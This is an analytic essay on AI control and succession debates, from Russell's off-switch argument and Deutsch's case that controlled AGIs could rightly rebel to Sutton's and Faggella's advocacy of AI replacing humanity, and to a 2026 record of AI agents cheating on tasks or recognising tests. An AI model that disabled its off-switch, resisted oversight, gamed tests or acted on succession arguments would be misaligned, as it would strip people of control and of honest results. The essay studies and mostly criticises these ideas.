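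The same uncertainty gives Robby a reason to keep his off-switch. Suppose he thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to Harriet and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If he disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If he leaves the switch alone, Harriet will stop the plan if it is bad, so the expected value rises to 6. A robot certain of her preferences would gain nothing from the switch.

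This works only as long as Harriet is a good judge. If she made the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, the switch would be useless to Robby. If he became 95 per cent sure that the plan was good, an error rate of 5 per cent would be enough to make it useless. The better Robby knows Harriet, the fewer mistakes she can make before he has a reason to ignore her. Russell says that the machine will never be completely certain, but on these numbers it wouldn't need to be certain to have that reason. Harriet might also find the switch hard to press. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, warns in *The Rights of Machines* that people will struggle to turn off a computer that has befriended them and makes "spectacularly compelling pleas for survival".

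Russell acknowledges other difficulties. People often act against their own preferences, as when a chess player loses without meaning to. Their preferences also conflict. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and he suggests that machines might have to ignore that enjoyment. Somebody must then decide which preferences count, and neither he nor Tegmark explains who should.

The historian of technology George Dyson thinks the search for guarantees is hopeless. In *The Third Law*, he proposes that any system complicated enough to be intelligent is too complicated to understand. People can still build what they don't understand, so this limit offers no protection. "Provably 'good' AI is a myth," he writes, and our relationship with true AI will rest on faith.

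Dyson states his law without proving it, and it doesn't directly refute Russell. Russell wants to define a problem so that people would be happy with any machine that solved it perfectly. Someone could prove that a definition meets this standard without understanding how a particular machine works. But before trusting the machine, they would also need to know that it was solving Russell's problem and not one that only looked similar during testing. Dyson's skepticism is much more convincing on this second point, particularly if nobody wrote the machine's rules by hand. Tegmark, who in 2019 asked only for research on alignment, later worked on AI with mathematical proofs of safety.

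Dyson also describes a kind of control that no person exercises. Drivers report their speed in exchange for a live traffic map, and before long the map is directing the traffic. The company that runs the map could turn it off, but nobody decides where the cars go. Tegmark's chapter is about a superintelligence with its own goals, and it offers little guidance on preventing this kind of control.

### Should machines stay under human control?

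Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, expects "cyborgs and superminds" to lead evolution after several generations of coexistence with humans, especially in space, where human bodies do badly. In *The Unity of Intelligence*, he argues that computers' advantages over brains, such as speed and exact memory, look permanent, while the brain's advantages, including its dense three-dimensional wiring and its ability to repair itself, look temporary. He guesses that engineers will need many decades, but not many centuries, to catch up. He ends with a line from an Olaf Stapledon novel that compares humans to *Archaeopteryx*, the feathered dinosaur, which Wilczek calls a noble creature and a bridge to greater ones.

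Wilczek is making a forecast and doesn't say that anyone should hasten the outcome. Tegmark can reply that a forecast doesn't settle what we should choose, and he can ask whether the superminds would be conscious. Wilczek argues that they could be, because if engineers duplicated the physical processes in a brain, we would have as much reason to call the copy conscious as we have with other people. But he expects the most powerful minds to be very different from human brains, and his argument about copies gives us much less reason to think those minds would be conscious. If they were conscious and kind, Tegmark's cosmic premise would give him little reason to object.

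Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, objects to keeping AGIs under control. He uses "thinking" to mean only the creation of new explanations, and argues that anything able to think in this sense is a person. An AGI could learn chess, get bored with it or invent a better game. In his view, engineers who made an AGI unable to stop playing chess would commit the same wrong as parents who raised a child to be unable to choose a path in life, and AGIs treated this way would be entitled to rebel. As a safeguard, he proposes giving AGIs full human rights and raising them as members of an open society.

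If Deutsch is right, Russell's robot Robby is a slave. Russell could say that Robby isn't acting against his will, since pleasing Harriet is all he wants. Deutsch would answer that somebody made him incapable of wanting anything else. Tegmark's formula, that AI should understand, adopt and retain our goals, faces the same objection, which he doesn't answer. He rejects a perfectly obedient superintelligence because of what its owner might order, but doesn't consider whether obedience would wrong the machine. This is a serious omission because he thinks conscious beings give the universe its meaning.

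Dennett and Deutsch disagree about whether an AGI could be a responsible member of society. Dennett once challenged his students to describe a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thinks such a robot would, "like Superman", be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Prison would barely trouble it, and taking it apart wouldn't kill it as long as a copy of its software survived.

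Deutsch replies that a running copy of an AGI needs hardware, which the original would have to share. Courts could also fine an AGI, reducing the resources it can use. He adds that fear of punishment isn't the main reason decent people keep their promises. Deutsch wins this argument as long as the courts are stronger than the AGI. But a fine wouldn't deter an AGI that can ignore the court, which is the case Tegmark worries about.

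Deutsch denies that such a gap would open. Any general-purpose computer can carry out the computations of any other, so he concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, and that technology can even out differences in speed and memory. But these differences may be enormous. Wilczek compares computer clock rates with the firing of neurons and estimates that electronic processing is nearly a billion times faster. People would have to close that gap before anyone exploited it. Tegmark can also point out that neither intelligence nor having rights gives an AGI good goals.

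Church wants people to worry less about "us-versus-them" and more about the rights of all sentient beings as minds become more varied. He asks whether, if a machine convincingly claims to feel pain or happiness, people should deny it rights because its experience might differ from theirs. He notes that humans may want to read and change the minds of computers whose decisions they dislike, and wonders whether machines could fairly ask the same of humans.

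Tegmark's opening, in which consciousness wakes the universe up, fits Church's view better than it fits his later appeals to humanity. But rights protect people only if the strongest party respects them, so Church still needs something like Tegmark's alignment. The two also disagree about value. Church writes that the ultimate value is the "survival of genes and memes" (units of heredity and culture). By that standard, unconscious machines that preserved human culture forever would be a success, but Tegmark would call a universe containing only those machines a waste of space.

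### What reviewers thought

Kelsey Piper of *Vox*, in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2019), observed that the experts in *Possible Minds* agreed on which questions were critical but disagreed on almost everything else, "even basic definitions". The differing definitions of AGI are a real problem in the book. Tegmark defines AGI by the tasks it can do, while Pinker doubts that the concept is coherent. Deutsch's AGI chooses its own goals by definition. A machine that did every human job but never questioned its instructions would therefore be an AGI for Tegmark but only a tool for Deutsch, whose definition implies that it could not be enslaved.

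The harshest criticism came from the philosopher Evan Selinger, who wrote in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that the contributors mostly "underplay or quickly move past the supersized consequences of supersized corporate ambitions" (quoted on downes.ca). Selinger (2019), in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, calls Pinker's optimism "Pollyannaish". He argues that cameras that can recognize suspicious behavior in real time are coming, and that rational debate alone won't stop them. He finds Tallinn just as naive for comparing corporations to machines with interests of their own but then hoping that spreading the message about AI risk will be enough.

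Selinger follows the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks technology billionaires fear a ruthless superintelligence because they are ruthless themselves. He applies this idea to Tegmark's comparison of an obedient superintelligence to Eichmann. Even if Chiang is right about the billionaires, their motives don't show that the danger is unreal. The comparison also supports Selinger's case more than he admits, because Tegmark is warning about what a powerful machine would do for its owner, which would most likely be a company.

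The charge of neglect isn't true of the whole book. Brooks attacks companies that exploit their users, and the inventor Danny Hillis, in a summary on Brockman's page, describes corporations as "hybrid superintelligences" whose actions don't always serve the people who created them. The charge is fairer when applied to Tegmark's chapter, because he blames the profit motive for much of the rush to AGI but proposes no limits on what companies may build.

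## Tegmark's turn to prohibition and the open advocates of AI succession, 2020–2026

In 2019 Tegmark wanted researchers to solve goal alignment before anyone built AGI, but he did not say what people should do if the research fell behind. By 2023 he thought it had fallen behind, and he began asking companies to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared rules that made advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said that "unelected tech leaders"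 must not make that decision.

More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading lab paused. Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Six months would hardly have been enough to solve a problem that Wiener had raised in 1950, so the letter was mainly a test of whether the labs could stop at all.

A month after the letter, Tegmark wrote an essay for *Time*, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), named after a film in which people ignore an approaching comet. He argued that people would try to deflect a real asteroid but were responding to superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation. In the 2019 chapter he had said that the date of AGI hardly mattered on a cosmic scale, but he now said it mattered a great deal, because experts expected AGI within twenty years and superintelligence could follow quickly. He called the race between nations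 suicidal because only the superintelligence would win it.

Tegmark also wrote that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction. This matches a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, but only about 17 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied. The median estimate fell to 5 per cent when the question was worded differently, though even that would be a good reason for caution.

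### Proofs instead of good intentions

Tegmark's research had by then moved from cosmology to machine learning. In 2020 he and Silviu-Marian Udrescu published AI Feynman, a program that looks for the formula behind a table of numbers, and used it to rediscover 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A neural network might predict the same numbers equally well, but it stores what it has learned in weights that people can't read, whereas they can check a formula.

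In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose argument about off-switches Russell had borrowed, applied a similar idea to safety. They wanted people to demand a mathematical proof that an AI meets a written specification. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because even a superintelligence couldn't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. For neural networks, they suggested using AI to extract what a network has learned, turn it into ordinary code and prove things about the code. Secure chips would run a program only if it had a valid proof.

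The 2023 plan dropped the 2019 requirement that the machine understand, adopt and retain people's goals. The machine could have almost any goals, as long as the proofs ruled out dangerous actions.

Dyson, who had called provably good AI a myth, still has a point. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything people care about. The method is therefore more promising for confining a machine than for giving it good values. Engineers can specify that a chip must stop when its license expires, but nobody knows how to write "do not harm people" as a formula. Any proof about events in the physical world also depends on a mathematical model of that world.

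### The superintelligence statement

Jan Jekielek of Epoch TV interviewed Tegmark in June 2025. Metacast's *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025) lists the interview under a title about creating an "alien species" that would replace us. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025) quotes him as saying there that people were "much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it.

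That October his institute launched a new one-sentence statement, which Hardin (2026) quotes in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. They do not say who would enforce the prohibition or decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

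Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wilczek signed, along with Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is an odd description of a text that uses the word "prohibition", but the demand does work like drug licensing, under which companies may not sell a new drug until they have shown that it is safe.

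Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the institute's own poll doesn't show this. It found that 5 per cent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95 per cent may not all oppose a race. The more relevant figure is the 64 per cent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

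The first condition requires scientists to expect that the machine will be controllable, so it would rule out even a kind and conscious successor if people could not control it. The second requires the public to agree, and a company or a group of experts cannot agree on its behalf. This addresses a question Tegmark left open in 2019, when he asked who the "us" was in Wiener's warning.

The institute now recommends AI tools, as Dennett did in *Possible Minds*. Hardin writes that the signatories favor controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. But Tegmark has not given up on superintelligence altogether. MIT News quotes him telling *The Guardian* that building and controlling it could be "the greatest empowerment moment in human history".

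### Why agree to stop being in charge?

Tegmark was blunter in October 2026, when he spoke to the physicist Brian Keating. According to InternetUA's *Superintelligent AI Could Become a New Species* (2026, in Ukrainian), he said people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species rather than a tool, because a species is something that can maintain its own complexity and copy itself. He said robots smarter and stronger than people could clear land, build factories and produce more robots. He then asked whether people would still be in charge of the Earth and, if not, why they should agree to give up control.

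His definition of a species is too loose to prove much, since a computer worm also copies itself and nobody expects one to replace humanity. The factories matter more, because today's AI depends on people for its chips and electricity, and a machine that could supply both would no longer have that reason to keep people around.

Tegmark also updated his anthill analogy, imagining robots that want to cover California with data centers and start demolishing homes. When the residents resist, the robots treat them as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defense. He said that people keep horses because horses are useful or likable, but destroy ants that get in the way. He complained that those who expect humans to stay in charge never explain how they would control billions of faster and smarter machines.

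Tegmark still thinks the danger is competence rather than malice, and he still wants people to choose their future. But he is no longer at ease about losing control. In 2017 he thought that a takeover by machines need not be bad. One of the futures he imagined in *Life 3.0* was a world that had permanently banned research leading to superintelligence, and he called it "1984", after Orwell's novel. He isn't asking for that world now, because the prohibition he supports is conditional, but he has not explained how governments could enforce a long ban without some of the surveillance that the name implied.

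Tegmark has changed his mind less about alignment. Anyone who says that researchers must solve alignment before AGI arrives already implies that nobody should build AGI until they have. In 2019 he relied on more research funding to get alignment solved in time, and now he wants the law to make developers wait until it is.

### The case for succession

While Tegmark moved towards prohibition, some people argued openly for the future he feared, in which AI replaces humanity. The best known is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Andrew Barto.

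Sutton presented his view in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, and in September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide the matter, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

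The last step of Sutton's argument resembles Tegmark's claim that a superintelligence "will therefore prevail" and has the same weakness, because intelligence is only one source of power. The first step describes current conditions, which treaties can change. If the major powers agreed on a prohibition and enforced it, the third step would fail too. Sutton's argument also doesn't show that succession would be good, even if it is inevitable.

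Sutton bases this on a view of cosmic evolution in which the universe produced stars, then planets, then living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work. Now, in his view, it is producing minds that other minds design and understand. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this and can choose to see the machines as their offspring. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, traces the idea to Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1987 that machines would surpass "everything we know" and that people could take pride in them as descendants.

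A long trend does not create a duty to continue it, though it is appealing to see AI succession as part of one, and people might see it that way if the machines turned out well. Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in replacement himself, accepts in *AI Is Not Your Tool or Slave. It Is Your Successor* that no law of physics keeps humans on top. He thinks machines will inevitably surpass humans in nearly every ability that matters, but denies it follows that they should take over. The comparison with children is also flawed, because parents who raise a gifted child do not commit their neighbors to being replaced by it.

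Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj, bases his case for AI succession on moral superiority. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep expanding what he calls "potentia", the full range of powers by which life survives and grows. He argues that if such a mind had a richer experience than any human and acted more wisely, keeping humans in charge would sacrifice something better for something worse.

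Faggella thinks the present AI race is likely to produce an unworthy successor, and he wants governments to coordinate to slow the race. He and Tegmark could therefore both support a halt today and disagree only about what should follow.

Shapiro objects that Faggella's conclusion requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and asks who is entitled to make that judgment. Faggella's conclusion doesn't require that much, since a hospital can replace a good doctor with a better one without deciding that the first was beyond help. But the first doctor still has a life after being replaced, and humanity might not. Even if a being is better than we are, that alone doesn't entitle it to take what we have.

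The third argument is the one Page used against Musk, that favoring carbon over silicon is species bias. This is a good argument for giving conscious machines rights, as Deutsch and Church proposed, but a much weaker one for succession, because equal consideration also protects existing people. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought a human who sided with them would have to answer whose side he was on. Tegmark's chapter lacked a premise like Williams's loyalty to humanity.

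All three arguments assume that people could recognize a good successor. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and a machine without experiences could describe them movingly after training on human writing. Its values are just as hard to inspect. If people would hand over the world to any machine that seemed kind, even a machine that cared nothing for people would have reason to seem kind. Anyone who could reliably tell the difference would have solved a large part of alignment, so Faggella needs the same research as Tegmark. A mistake might be permanent, because people could not take back control from something much more powerful than themselves.

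Succession also raises the question of consent. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, claims that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. Torres offers no survey to support this, but the successionists have no evidence of broad support either. Some of their sympathizers expect people to favor succession once they understand what it offers. In that case, the successionists should be willing to wait until people do.

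### Musk's bootloader

Musk's opinion is less clear. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) recounts, he wrote that he hoped humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was becoming more probable. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. In April 2025 he repeated the observation but did not express the hope. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

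The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real views. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which Musk had sued, also took him to mean that people were building a successor species. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning while keeping his concerns about safety. The metaphor fits either reading, because a bootloader stops running once its work is done but usually stays on the disk.

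Two months later Musk declined to describe humanity as just a bootloader, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Surpass Humans* (2026). He told a *Tablet* podcast that humans had shown they can survive on Earth, while digital superintelligence had not proved reliable. He said people might be like a tribe of chimpanzees compared with the machines but would still be civilization's best safety net. He also said there was some chance that superintelligence would kill everyone or nearly everyone.

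This makes the most alarming reading of the October post less likely. But Musk gives an engineer's reason for keeping a backup, which would disappear if the machines ran without trouble for a thousand years. He doesn't say whether people should then have any influence over the future.

### Torres's objection to the label

As these views spread, writers began to call the people who held them "successionists". The statistician Olle Häggström criticized them on his Substack, and Sigal Samuel of *Vox* defined them as people who consider AI humanity's "rightful heir", even at the cost of extinction. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a much larger group. Many people who warn about AI also want posthumans to take over, but they want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

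Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written about merging with machines and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might help humanity transcend its physical limits. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk very seriously, wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres argues that such people and the successionists disagree over who should replace humanity. Moravec's views support this account, since he expected people to transfer their minds into machines and also spoke of machines as descendants.

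Torres is right that wanting alignment does not mean wanting ordinary humans to remain in charge. But calling all these people "pro-extinctionist" goes too far. Torres admits that one can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace humanity, and that Amodei would probably never say the species should die out. The label depends on a prediction that posthumans would see ordinary people as useless and in the way, but someone can overlook that danger without wanting it to happen. The prediction itself may well be correct, and Tegmark said much the same about robots in his interview with Keating.

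Part of this criticism applies to Tegmark. In *Life 3.0* he divides life into three stages. Bacteria, at the first stage, can change only by evolving. Humans can redesign their "software" by learning, and Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well. Shapiro thinks no one has better expressed the idea of humanity as a stepping stone. Tegmark was describing abilities, and he didn't say that each stage must replace the one before. But he most wanted to preserve consciousness of any kind, and in 2019 he hoped that superintelligence would help it spread through the cosmos, a vision that doesn't require ordinary humans to be there.

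The prohibition is compatible with that vision too, because the signatories want it to end if the two conditions are met. Wilczek signed, although he had predicted in *Possible Minds* that superminds would lead evolution within a few generations. People who never want superintelligence can support the same demand as people who want it in fifty years. If the conditions were ever met, they would have to face the disagreement Torres describes. Tegmark's question to Keating suggests he would now insist on humans staying in charge, but the cosmic argument of his chapter gives him no reason to.

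### The deadline in 2026

The 2019 plan's deadline for researchers was the arrival of AGI, which may now be close. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). At Puerto Rico in 2015, the median guess for human-level AGI had been 2055.

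Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. Tegmark's AGI must match humans at every cognitive task, including those only experts can do, so it could arrive later. Legg is only one forecaster, and his company is trying to build what he is forecasting. But if he is roughly right, researchers have years rather than decades.

They have not finished the work. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8 per cent.

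Encouragingly, three of the most capable models cheated far less than the worst performers, so cheating does not simply increase with ability. But small rates add up when people use agents constantly. If runs were independent, an agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs (1 − 0.992^100).

It is hard to infer an agent's goals from how often it cheats. An agent may cheat because it misunderstood the task, or because its training rewarded passing tests by any means. In Tegmark's terms, the first is a failure to understand people's goals and the second is a failure to adopt them, but a cheating rate counts both the same way. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may care about doing honest work, may have recognized that it was being tested, or may have cheated in ways the testers missed. Such tests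 also don't show whether an agent would keep its goals after redesigning itself, or how it would behave once people could no longer stop it.
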